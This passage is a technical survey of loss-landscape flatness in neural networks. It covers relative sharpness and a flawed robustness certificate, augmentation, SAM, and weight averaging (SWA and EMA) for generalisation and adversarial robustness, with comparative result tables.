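where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. They call this measure relative sharpness.

The sum shrinks as the network becomes more confident, so overconfidence alone can make the loss look flat, as it can in language-model pretraining. $\kappa$ is just as low when the network is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right.

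Walter and colleagues attacked four kinds of convolutional network with ten-step PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising until it levelled off. They interpret the peak as the decision boundary, where the network's predictions are least certain. Beyond it, the attack reaches a flat region where the network predicts the wrong class with high confidence. On CIFAR-100, the original images were already in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again ended in a flat one.

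Adversarial training moves this flat region further from the original image. Walter and colleagues trained WideResNets with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them at 12/255. In networks trained with limits above 5/255, the attacked images stayed in sharp regions throughout the attack, while in those trained with the smallest limits they soon reached flat regions. A 50-step attack at 24/255 reached flat regions in the more robust networks too. Low sharpness at the attacked image can therefore be a sign that the attack has fully succeeded.

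The pattern was weaker in three language models under an attack that searches for text to append to a harmful request. In one of them, Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attacked prompts on average stayed in fairly sharp regions. Walter and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack would find flat regions, but they did not test this.

In the later paper *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) changed the sharpness of trained networks without retraining them, by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. A large factor makes the network more confident and the loss around most images flatter. Under a very weak attack, with a length of at most 0.025, larger factors reduced the rise in loss almost to zero. With a factor of 50, the loss of a typical example stayed nearly constant for most of the attack and then rose sharply.

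This experiment confirms that low sharpness can mean that loss rises slowly close to an image, but it does not show that flatter networks make fewer mistakes under attack. Scaling all scores does not change any predicted class, so the same altered images fool the network before and after. The flattening only delays the rise in loss until just before the predicted class changes.

### A certificate from relative sharpness

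Walter and colleagues also derive a certificate, a distance within which no change to an image can raise its loss by more than a chosen amount. The derivation again turns a change in the input into a change in the weights:

1. Assume that an image change of length $\delta$ moves the features by at most $L\delta$, and that every feature vector is at least $r$ long. The relative change in the features is then at most $\Delta = L\delta/r$.
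2. Because the last layer is linear, a weight change of relative size $\Delta$ has the same effect on the scores.
3. A Taylor expansion limits the rise in loss to $\Delta\|w\|\|\nabla_w\ell\| + \tfrac12\Delta^2\kappa$, plus a third-order remainder.
4. At a minimum, set the gradient to zero.

With $k$ classes and $m$ features, this leaves

$$\ell(x') - \ell(x) \;\le\; \frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\delta^3}{24r^3}\,km\,L^6.$$

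Solving for $\delta$ gives the certified distance. It grows as $\kappa$ falls, but only up to a limit, because the second term does not depend on $\kappa$. A flat last layer therefore cannot compensate for a feature extractor whose output changes greatly with small changes to the image. Walter and colleagues intend the bound to explain this dependence, not to provide tight guarantees, and computing $L$ exactly is intractable for large networks.

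Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that the certificate can be false. The error is in the fourth step. At a minimum of the training loss, the examples' gradients average to zero, but each individual gradient is generally not zero.

Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with the input $x = 1$, two in class 1 and one in class 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of two thirds, where the gradients of the three examples cancel. But the loss on a class 1 example still has a slope, and moving $x$ from 1 to 0.99 raises that loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the published limit of 0.000011. According to the certificate, any change in $x$ of up to 0.030 should keep the rise within 0.0001, yet this change of only 0.01 causes a rise 23 times as large.

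The omitted slope also matters in trained networks. Opazo perturbed the last-layer features of five ResNets on 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images, in the direction that increases the loss fastest. When the perturbation was 0.1% of the feature vector's length, the slope term was typically over ten times the curvature term, and the loss rose by more than the curvature term for every network and image.

Restoring the slope gives a valid bound. Let $d$ be a change to the features, $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and $D$ the largest distance between the weight rows of two classes. Then

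$$\ell(\phi+d)-\ell(\phi) \;\le\; \|d\|\,\|g\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2.$$

This bound holds for every example, whether or not training has reached a minimum. It was nearly exact for the smallest perturbations Opazo tried, but typically 38 times too high at 1% of the feature length. The bound applies to perturbed features, so a guarantee for images still requires a reliable value of $L$.

$\kappa$ itself has a separate flaw. Adding the same vector to every class's weight row adds the same number to every score, so $\|w\|^2$ changes but the probabilities do not. In the counterexample, the rows are 0 and 0.69. Adding 10 to both raises $\|w\|^2$ from 0.48 to 214, which increases $\kappa$ by a factor of almost 450. This differs from the rescaling objection, because multiplying the features by a constant and dividing $w$ by it leaves $\kappa$ unchanged.

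Adding the same vector to every row changes the simplified $\kappa$ but not the exact relative flatness. $\kappa$ is still an upper bound on the exact value after the shift, so this flaw alone makes the certified distance arbitrary but not false. Subtracting the average row from every row gives the smallest $\kappa$ for the same predictions. In five ResNets that Opazo trained normally, $\kappa$ started only 10% to 12% above this minimum. Setting one class's row to zero, a standard convention in statistics, doubles $\kappa$ on average.

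### Relative flatness as a training target

The same flaw affects experiments that change $\kappa$ during training. Opazo discusses a 2025 study by Han and colleagues, who used $\kappa$ as a regulariser to test whether flatness is necessary for grokking, in which a network memorises its training data long before it generalises. If keeping $\kappa$ high during training also prevents generalisation, this looks like evidence that flatness causes generalisation.

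But the gradient of $\kappa$ depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the network has. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions, shifting the rows of one network in each pair until $\kappa$ was 100 times as large. After a single update with the regulariser, the predictions of every pair differed. In the five pairs of fully trained ResNets, some probabilities differed by 0.99 or more. The predictions of pairs trained with the centred version of $\kappa$ still matched almost to machine precision. The factor of 100 is deliberately extreme, so the test doesn't measure how much the flaw affects normal training.

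In longer runs on CIFAR-10, the regulariser lowered test accuracy by 10.6 points on average, and accuracy recovered after Opazo removed it and changed the optimiser settings as planned. This drop does not show that flatness is necessary for generalisation, because the regulariser can also increase $\kappa$ by enlarging the part common to all rows, which does not affect predictions. The account of grokking requires runs to memorise the training set first and then generalise late, but only some runs did so.

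### Flat weights through data augmentation

Augmentation is another way to test whether flatter networks are more robust, because it changes the training images without attacking them. Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* that some augmentations flatten the loss landscape in weight space. If the augmented images fill a small neighbourhood around each original, training keeps the loss low throughout that neighbourhood. By the same correspondence between input and weight changes, the loss should also stay low when the weights change slightly.

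Their theorem is weaker than this description suggests. It proves only that the sharpest perfect solution with augmentation is at least as flat as the sharpest perfect solution without it. Training may not end at either of these solutions.

The experiments partly agree with the theory. Yoo and Yoon trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with five augmentations. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix produce at least some images close to the originals, and each gave flatter weights on three measures. DeepAug and StyleAug produce almost no such images, and both raised worst-case sharpness. Mason-Williams and colleagues had found higher sharpness with augmentation, but their measures did not correct for differences in training loss.

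The table compares sharpness with test error on CIFAR-10 for corrupted images and for PGD attacks that limit either the total length of the perturbation or the change to each pixel value.

| Augmentation | Worst-case sharpness | Error, corrupted | Error, length limit | Error, per-pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.28 | 30.5% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 7.42 | 15.2% | 70.7% | 99.6% |
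| RandAugment | 7.32 | 19.7% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 9.19 | 10.6% | 65.2% | 99.5% |
| DeepAug | 11.13 | 31.9% | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| StyleAug | 19.84 | 30.5% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

The three flatter networks do much better on corrupted images and somewhat better under the length-limited attack. Of these three, though, the sharpest, PixMix, is the most robust to both. Under the per-pixel limit, every network fails on at least 98% of images, and every augmentation slightly raises the error. On Tiny ImageNet, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix flattened the weights but raised the error under the length-limited attack by 1 to 6 points. Flatness from augmentation therefore doesn't reliably indicate adversarial robustness, even when the network also handles corrupted images better.

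### Protection at different attack sizes

Wei and colleagues propose SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more than robustness. Their own results include a strong competitor, adversarial training with a very small limit. The table compares SAM with training against attacks of length 16/255, again under ten-step PGD:

| Dataset and training | Clean | 1/255 per pixel value | 2/255 per pixel value |
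|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10, SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, length 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-100, SGD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100, SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 28.3% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial, length 16/255 | 74.8% | 52.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, mild adversarial training has almost the same clean accuracy as SAM and is far more robust, so the main reason to choose SAM is that it takes less computation. On CIFAR-100, there is a trade-off, because SAM is 3.9 points more accurate on clean images. SAM is a reasonable choice there for someone who wants some protection against changes of about 1/255 but won't accept any loss of clean accuracy.

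SAM alone does not defend against perturbations at the usual limit of 8/255. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the robust accuracy of these SAM networks at 8/255 can be at most 15.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.5% on CIFAR-100. In the AWP experiments, plain adversarial training of the same architecture reached 52.8% and 27.2% under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

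## Averaging the weights instead

SAM and AWP are designed to find flat weights by perturbing the network at every training step. Weight averaging instead takes an average of the weights reached during training and uses it as the final network, without changing the training steps. Ruppert (1988) and Polyak (1990) developed the idea for noisy optimisation in general. Deep learning uses two main versions, stochastic weight averaging (SWA) and the exponential moving average (EMA).

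### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced SWA in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. It works as follows:

1. Train with SGD as usual for about 75% of the planned epochs. (For some networks, they completed the normal training first.)
2. Continue with a fairly high learning rate. It can be constant, or it can fall steadily over a few epochs and then jump back up, in repeated cycles.
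3. Save the weights after every epoch if the learning rate is constant, or at the end of every cycle, when it is lowest. Add each saved set to the average.
4. At the end, pass the training data through the averaged network once to recompute its batch-normalisation statistics.

If the average already contains $n$ sets of weights, adding another set $w$ gives

$$w_{\mathrm{SWA}} \leftarrow \frac{n\,w_{\mathrm{SWA}} + w}{n+1},$$

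so every saved set counts equally. The learning rate has to stay high because SGD would otherwise barely move between saves, and the average would hardly differ from the last set. A value between the highest and lowest rates of the normal schedule usually worked best.

The last step is necessary because batch normalisation uses a mean and standard deviation recorded during training. The averaged network has never processed any data, so the recorded values come from the individual networks whose weights were averaged. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that averaged networks with outdated statistics did no better than chance.

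SWA stores one extra copy of the weights during training. This raises total memory use by only about 10%, because most of the memory holds intermediate results for backpropagation. SWA updates the average at most once per epoch, and each epoch has hundreds of gradient steps, so the extra computation is negligible. The final network is no larger than one trained without SWA.

The table gives the average test accuracy over three runs. Izmailov and colleagues chose the number of epochs for SGD so that training longer no longer improved accuracy.

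| Dataset and network | SGD | SWA, same number of epochs | SWA, 50% more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.55% | 73.91% | 74.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 78.49% | 79.77% | 80.35% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 80.82% | 81.46% | 82.15% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.25% | 93.59% | 93.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 95.28% | 95.56% | 95.83% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.18% | 96.45% | 96.79% |

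With the same number of epochs, SWA gains 0.6 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA raised the accuracy of a published ResNet-50 from 76.15% to 76.97% and that of a ResNet-152 from 78.31% to 78.94%. The ImageNet baselines did not receive ten more epochs of SGD, so the extra training may account for part of the gain.

### Exponential moving averages

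An EMA changes after every training step:

$$\bar w \leftarrow \tau\,\bar w + (1-\tau)\,w.$$

The decay constant $\tau$ is slightly below 1. The average multiplies the weights from $k$ steps ago by $(1-\tau)\tau^k$, so their contribution gradually shrinks. As a rule of thumb, the average covers the last $1/(1-\tau)$ steps. With $\tau = 0.999$, that is 1,000 steps, which together make up 63% of the average.

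SWA averages a limited number of late checkpoints equally and needs a high learning rate, while an EMA is updated throughout training and is usually used with an ordinary schedule in which the learning rate falls. Izmailov and colleagues found that an EMA with such a schedule performed about as well as SGD alone at the end of training. An EMA needs one extra copy of the weights, and updating it at every step takes little time compared with backpropagation.

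Studies of adversarial training often mix up the names SWA and EMA. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022), for instance, says "SWA" has a constant that researchers commonly set to 0.995, which makes it an EMA.

### Cancelling noise

Averaging can help even where the curvature is the same everywhere. Suppose that SGD on the loss $\tfrac12 w^2$ visits the points $+1$, $-1$, $+0.8$ and $-0.6$. Their losses are 0.5, 0.5, 0.32 and 0.18, with a mean of 0.375. The average of the four points is 0.05, where the loss is only 0.00125. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so the average is in no flatter a region than the other points. Its loss is lower because the positive and negative deviations from the minimum mostly cancel.

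Averaging the weights can greatly improve accuracy in real networks. Izmailov and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs with a constant learning rate of 0.05. The individual networks stayed at about 65% accuracy, but a network using the average of the weights from epoch 140 onwards reached 81.7%.

Averaging the weights also approximates an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the $i$-th network's weights and the average $\bar w$. For a single output $f$,

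$$f(w_i) \approx f(\bar w) + \nabla f(\bar w)^\top\Delta_i,$$

with an error of order $\|\Delta_i\|^2$. The $\Delta_i$ add up to zero, so the linear terms vanish from the mean prediction. The averaged network therefore differs from the ensemble only by second-order terms, although the individual networks differ from one another to first order. In a test on CIFAR-100, successive networks assigned the same class to at most 87.3% of the test images, while the averaged network agreed with their ensemble on 95.3%.

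Noise cancellation explains why the averaged network beats the networks it is made from, but it doesn't fully explain why SWA beats SGD with a falling learning rate, since lowering the learning rate also removes noise. For a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, SGD reached a slightly lower training loss than SWA, yet its test error was about 1.5 points higher. If SWA did better only because it came closer to the training minimum, its training loss should have been lower than SGD's.

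The SWA solution was also flatter than SGD's. Izmailov and colleagues moved away from each in ten random directions, and the loss rose more slowly around SWA's. They found no loss barrier on the straight line between the two, so both lay in the same basin. SGD's solution was near the edge of a wide flat region, next to a steep rise, and SWA's was closer to the middle.

### Valleys with one steep side

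In *Asymmetric Valleys*, He, Huang and Yuan (2019) attribute this difference to the shape of the basin. In some directions, the loss rises steeply on one side of the minimum and slowly on the other. They argue that the averaged weights tend to lie on the gentler side, and that weights there perform better on new data.

A loss with one weight illustrates both parts of the argument. Let the training loss be $w$ for positive $w$ and $-5w$ for negative $w$. With a learning rate of 0.2, a step from the steep negative side moves the weight by 1, and a step from the gentle positive side moves it by 0.2. Starting at $-0.1$, gradient descent goes to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, then returns to $-0.1$ and repeats the cycle. It spends five of every six steps on the gentle side, and its average position is 0.4.

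Now suppose that the loss on new data has the same shape but has its minimum at either $+1$ or $-1$, each equally likely. At the training minimum, $w = 0$, the loss on new data is 5 or 1, with a mean of 3. At $w = 0.4$, it is 3 or 1.4, with a mean of 2.2. The average therefore has a higher training loss but a lower expected test loss, the pattern Izmailov and colleagues observed.

He and colleagues prove more general versions of both steps and tested the result on CIFAR-100. They trained each network with SWA and then ran SGD from the SWA solution at a low learning rate, to reach a point closer to the bottom of the same basin:

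| Network | Training accuracy, SWA | Training accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, SWA | Test accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 94.98% | 97.52% | 78.94% | 78.29% |
| ResNet-164 | 97.48% | 99.12% | 80.69% | 76.56% |
| DenseNet-100 | 99.84% | 99.87% | 72.29% | 71.46% |

SGD fits the training images better and the test images worse in every row. The 4.1-point gap for ResNet-164 is probably not typical, because Izmailov and colleagues measured 78.49% accuracy for ordinary SGD with a network of the same depth.

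The theory assumes that the training and test losses have the same shape apart from a shift. This held well in one direction through a ResNet-110's weight space, where shifting the test curve by 0.4 reduced its largest mismatch with the training curve from 0.223 to 0.034. He et al. found that the loss was asymmetric in random directions that increase every weight, but usually not in directions that increase some weights and decrease others.

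The asymmetry seems to come largely from batch normalisation. Directions that changed only the batch-normalisation weights were more asymmetric than directions that changed only the other weights. In a ResNet-110, batch-normalisation weights are 1.4% of the total, and averaging them alone raised accuracy more than averaging an equal number of other weights, though less than averaging all the weights.

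He and colleagues conclude that SWA's solution looks flatter because it lies at a different point in the same valley, not in a wider minimum. Sharpness measured around a single point can therefore depend as much on where that point lies in the valley as on the valley itself.

### Averaging and learning-rate decay

Both averaging and a falling learning rate reduce the noise in the weights, so their benefits overlap. For the loss $\tfrac12 cw^2$, suppose that each gradient contains independent noise with variance $s^2$. With a small constant learning rate $\alpha$, the weight ends up fluctuating around zero with a variance of about $\alpha s^2/(2c)$. The average over $n$ steps, for large $n$, has a variance of about $s^2/(c^2n)$. Averaging therefore removes as much noise as dividing the learning rate by

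$$\frac{\alpha c n}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $c = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this factor is 50. But if the schedule has already brought the learning rate close to zero, little noise is left to cancel.

Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested this overlap on seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly training methods reach target scores. The tasks include image classification, translation and speech recognition. They added averaging to NadamW, a relative of AdamW, with settings that earlier work had tuned heavily. They used both an EMA and LAWA, which averages the most recent checkpoints equally.

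With averaging, networks needed on average 78% as many steps to reach the target. Training on all the tasks took an estimated 636 GPU-hours without averaging, 548 with LAWA and 540 with an EMA, a reduction of about 15%. Averaging over roughly the last 1% of the planned training worked best. Longer averages included outdated weights, and shorter ones removed less noise. Averaging only shortens training if one knows the target in advance and stops on reaching it.

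Averaging improved the best score only slightly when training ran to the end. An averaged checkpoint from the middle of a long run scored about as well as a network trained with a shorter schedule, whose learning rate had already fallen. Ajroldi and colleagues also trained a speech-recognition network with three learning-rate schedules. Averaging improved the final result substantially when the rate stayed constant or fell only to half its maximum, but hardly at all when it fell to zero.

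Averaging could not fully replace the falling learning rate. Without a schedule, averaged networks did worse on every task except the reconstruction of medical images, where results varied widely between runs. Combining averaging with a falling learning rate gave the best results. These averages don't influence the training steps, but "schedule-free" methods use the average to compute their updates and have performed well on the same benchmark without a falling learning rate.

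SWA's gains on CIFAR are larger than this overlap would suggest, since its SGD baseline already used a falling learning rate. This may be because these networks are trained for hundreds of passes over a small dataset, so they benefit more from staying away from the exact training minimum.

### Averaging against robust overfitting

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, proposed averaging weights to counter robust overfitting, as a substitute for an ensemble. Training several networks adversarially takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear which network the attack should target. Images made to fool one network are not the worst case for the whole ensemble, while images made to fool the ensemble are too weak to train each network well. Averaging the weights from a single training run avoids both problems.

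Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) tested an EMA of the weights on CIFAR-10 in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. It raised robust accuracy and kept it high for about 25 epochs, so it mattered less when training stopped. The averaged network also reached about 50% accuracy against 40-step PGD early in training.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined SWA with distillation in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*. Distillation trains a network to match the predicted probabilities of networks that were already trained, which discourages extreme scores. They started averaging at the first cut in the learning rate, when overfitting begins. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than with early stopping. They also tested their network against attacks designed on other networks, to rule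 out that it only seemed robust because its gradients were useless to an attacker.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from averaging. According to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), distillation alone can reduce robust overfitting with well-chosen settings, and the effect of averaging may depend strongly on the starting epoch and the decay constant.

An EMA does not prevent robust overfitting, because the good weights from before robust accuracy declines gradually lose their influence on the average. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, observed that the averaged network also became less robust after the learning rate fell, though more slowly. They therefore looked for training images that would keep robust accuracy stable, so that every set of weights in the average would be good.

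Augmentation does this. Without averaging, cutout and mixup again failed to raise the best robust accuracy, but augmentation helped when Rebuffi and colleagues added an EMA with $\tau = 0.999$. CutMix, which replaces part of an image with part of another, worked best. The table gives robust accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, trained with TRADES and early stopping. The attack combines AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with MultiTargeted, another strong attack.

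| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.5 points |
| Small shifts | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.8 points |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% | about 5 points |

Without averaging, CutMix is slightly worse than small shifts. With averaging it is three points better.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by the link between averaging and ensembles. An ensemble works best if its members are equally good but make different mistakes. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed level after the learning rate dropped. Three networks from the same run had nearly the same accuracy, but on 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. With small shifts alone, later networks were less robust, so including more of them made the average worse. The best decay constant for small shifts was 0.9925, which covers about 130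 steps, while with CutMix longer averages were always better.

The first row of the table does not fit this explanation well. Robust overfitting should be at least as severe without augmentation, yet averaging helped most in that row. How much averaging helps evidently does not depend only on avoiding overfitting.

The next table compares small shifts with CutMix for averaged networks of different sizes. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10.

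| Network | Clean, small shifts | Clean, CutMix | Robust, small shifts | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 59.65% | 65.76% | 30.62% | 33.24% |

The figures for small shifts come from reproducing the training recipe of Gowal and colleagues. In 2021, 60.07% was a record for CIFAR-10 without additional images. CutMix raised both clean and robust accuracy for the WideResNets but lowered clean accuracy for the much smaller ResNet-18, which may not have had the capacity to fit the harder images.

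### Averaging against catastrophic overfitting

Averaging is harder to use with single-step adversarial training because a network can lose all its robustness within an epoch. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that ordinary averaging fails with FGSM and a random start. When the one-step attack produces poor adversarial examples, the resulting updates move the weights in a bad direction, and the average includes them. The paper proposes leaving the average unchanged on such steps, which it identifies from the network's accuracy on the attacked images.

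Pan instead uses the average to repair the network during training. To observe the collapse closely, Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved both the current weights and an EMA with $\tau = 0.9995$ every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, the current network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network stayed at 44% to 46% under the same attack.

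Pan then measured the loss on straight lines from the averaged weights to the current ones, repeating the attack at every point. After the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its PGD robustness along this line, but the FGSM training loss varied by no more than 7.5%. Pan therefore describes catastrophic overfitting as a drift of the weights in directions that barely affect the training loss, so minimising that loss does little to reverse the drift.

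Pan's explanation of why the average resists this drift is less convincing. Pan claims that random drift in the current weights, measured as squared distance, grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$, while the drift of their average shrinks like $1/T$. These claims are inconsistent, because if the weights follow a random walk with a squared distance of $\sigma^2T$, the squared distance of their equal average also grows, to about $\sigma^2T/3$. A simpler reason is that an EMA reacts slowly. With $\tau = 0.9995$, the last 100 steps make up only 5% of it.

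Because the average reacts slowly, it can also collapse late. In earlier benchmark runs on CIFAR-10, the current weights collapsed in 11 cases. The average also collapsed within 6 to 24 epochs in four of them, but did not collapse before the end of training in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, the average eventually collapsed in all nine cases that Pan could check.

To remedy this, Pan measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If it has fallen more than eight points below its best value, Pan replaces the current weights with the averaged ones and continues training from there. The underlying method combines a single-step attack with two penalties that keep the network's scores on clean and attacked images close together. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. LIET was the best earlier single-step method on CIFAR-10 among those that avoided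 large failures on the other datasets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

Pan's method matches averaged multi-step training on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on the other two datasets. It takes about half the time, at 1.05 hours per run instead of about two. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 80%.

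Most of these gains do not come from the reset. It never took effect in the runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and it took effect in only one of four runs on CIFAR-10. It helps by preventing failures. Without it, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the other two did as well as the runs with the reset.

The reset helps only if it happens early enough. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final robust accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of ten points, the reset came one epoch later, when the average already included some of the damaged weights, and the run ended at 7.94%. Resetting the same run at a fixed epoch just before the collapse gave 49.99%, so the benefit comes from returning to the average, however the reset is triggered.

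The reset does not work for every single-step method. With plain FGSM it reached 38.34%, about the same as using the averaged network, because the average drifts too. Pan calculates that four successful runs are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%, so they do not rule out frequent failures. In one collapsed run without the reset, robust accuracy fell on the test images but stayed high on the held-out images, so a reset triggered by the held-out images would have missed the failure.

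## Sharpness minimisation and averaging compared

SAM roughly doubles the computation of training, while stochastic weight averaging (SWA) adds almost none, so SAM has to do clearly better to be worth using. The paper that introduced SAM does not compare it with SWA, and neither do the papers on its best-known successors. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) tests both methods, and their combination, on 42 tasks.

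### Where the weights end up

Kaddour and colleagues closely examined a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and a graph network that summarises Python code from the Code2 dataset. They started ordinary training, SWA and SAM from the same initial weights, then measured the loss along straight lines between the final weights.

SWA ended in the same basin as ordinary training. The ordinary solution lay near the edge of this basin, as Izmailov and colleagues had found. SAM ended in a different basin, separated from the first by a high loss barrier.

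SAM runs with different radii also ended in different basins from one another, so the barrier does not mean that SAM finds a special kind of basin. SAM can also improve accuracy without changing basins, since Zhou and colleagues found no barrier when they switched from SGD to SAM late in training.

SAM's weights can lie close to a steep side of their basin. On CIFAR-100, moving them a tenth of the way towards the ordinary solution gave about twice the loss of an equal move in the opposite direction. Around SWA's weights, the two losses were nearly equal. The imbalance around SAM's weights fits the analysis by Bartlett and colleagues, in which SAM keeps jumping from one side of a valley to the other. Kaddour and colleagues therefore also averaged the weights that SAM passed through late in training, and the average lay further from the steep side.

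The table shows the largest Hessian eigenvalue, as the median over batches of training data:

| Network | Ordinary training | SWA | SAM | Averaged SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| Graph network, Code2 | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |

On CIFAR-100, flatter solutions had higher accuracy, but this pattern did not hold on Code2. SWA improved the Code2 test score by 0.83 points and SAM by 0.57, although SAM lowered the largest eigenvalue by a third and SWA left it unchanged. SAM's weights on Code2 were at a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some directions, and their training loss was 0.178, compared with 0.066 for SWA. Averaging the SAM weights moved the network away from the saddle and gave the best score of all.

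### Results on 42 tasks

The 42 tasks cover four fields. In self-supervised learning, a network learns features from images without labels and is tested on how well these features separate the classes. The language tasks are question answering and fine-tuning RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on tests of language understanding. The graph tasks use data such as molecules, protein interactions and citations between papers.

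Kaddour and colleagues ran every method with at least three random seeds. They used held-out data to choose SAM's radius, between 0.01 and 0.2, and the point at which averaging began, between 50% and 90% of the way through training. The table counts which method had the higher average score:

| Field | Tasks | SAM ahead | SWA ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Self-supervised learning on images | 12 | 4 | 8 |
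| Language | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Graphs | 12 | 2 | 10 |

The counts do not account for margins of error, which are larger than many of the differences, but the split between language and graphs is too consistent to be chance. The next table gives examples as percentage-point changes from ordinary training. The tasks use different scores, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task and network | Ordinary training | SWA | SAM | Averaged SAM |
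|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 80.93 | +1.62 | +1.82 | +2.24 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 80.86 | +1.88 | +2.33 | +2.60 |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained vision transformer | 92.77 | −0.12 | +0.19 | +0.13 |
| Answering trivia questions, language model | 67.74 | +0.40 | +0.89 | +0.92 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 87.41 | +0.08 | +0.39 | +0.35 |
| Properties of molecules, DeeperGCN | 25.65 | +1.90 | −0.13 | +1.34 |
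| Citations, GCN | 79.52 | −0.05 | +1.32 | +1.50 |
| Citations, GraphSAGE | 81.95 | +1.15 | −0.31 | +0.86 |

On image classification, SAM's lead over SWA was at most half a point. On both citation networks, changing the architecture by replacing one type of graph layer with another reversed the order of the methods.

Averaged SAM is the safest choice of the three, but not always the best. By Kaddour and colleagues' count, it beat the worse of SWA and SAM on 39 of the 42 tasks, but beat both on fewer than half. They conclude that these methods can gain up to 2.60 points and lose at most 0.30, but their own results include slightly larger losses, such as 0.46 points for averaged SAM on RTE, a small language test.

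### Where both methods fail

Neither sharpness minimisation nor averaging helped a GraphSAGE network predict protein functions. Along the lines between the solutions, the point with the lowest training loss was far from the point with the lowest test loss. Flatness is supposed to help when the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, but here the two were very different.

SWA did little for language models, apparently because the networks being averaged differed little. On one RoBERTa task, the scores of the SWA network and the ordinary one had a similarity of 0.98 on held-out data, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.91 on CIFAR-100. On RTE, averaging also moved the weights closer to a steep side of the loss surface, the opposite of its usual effect.

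SAM's gain can also depend on the base optimiser. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, SAM raised accuracy by 1.91 points with SGD but lowered it by 2.29 points with AdamW. Kaddour and colleagues ran this test with a single seed and an untuned radius, so the drop may be smaller with better settings.

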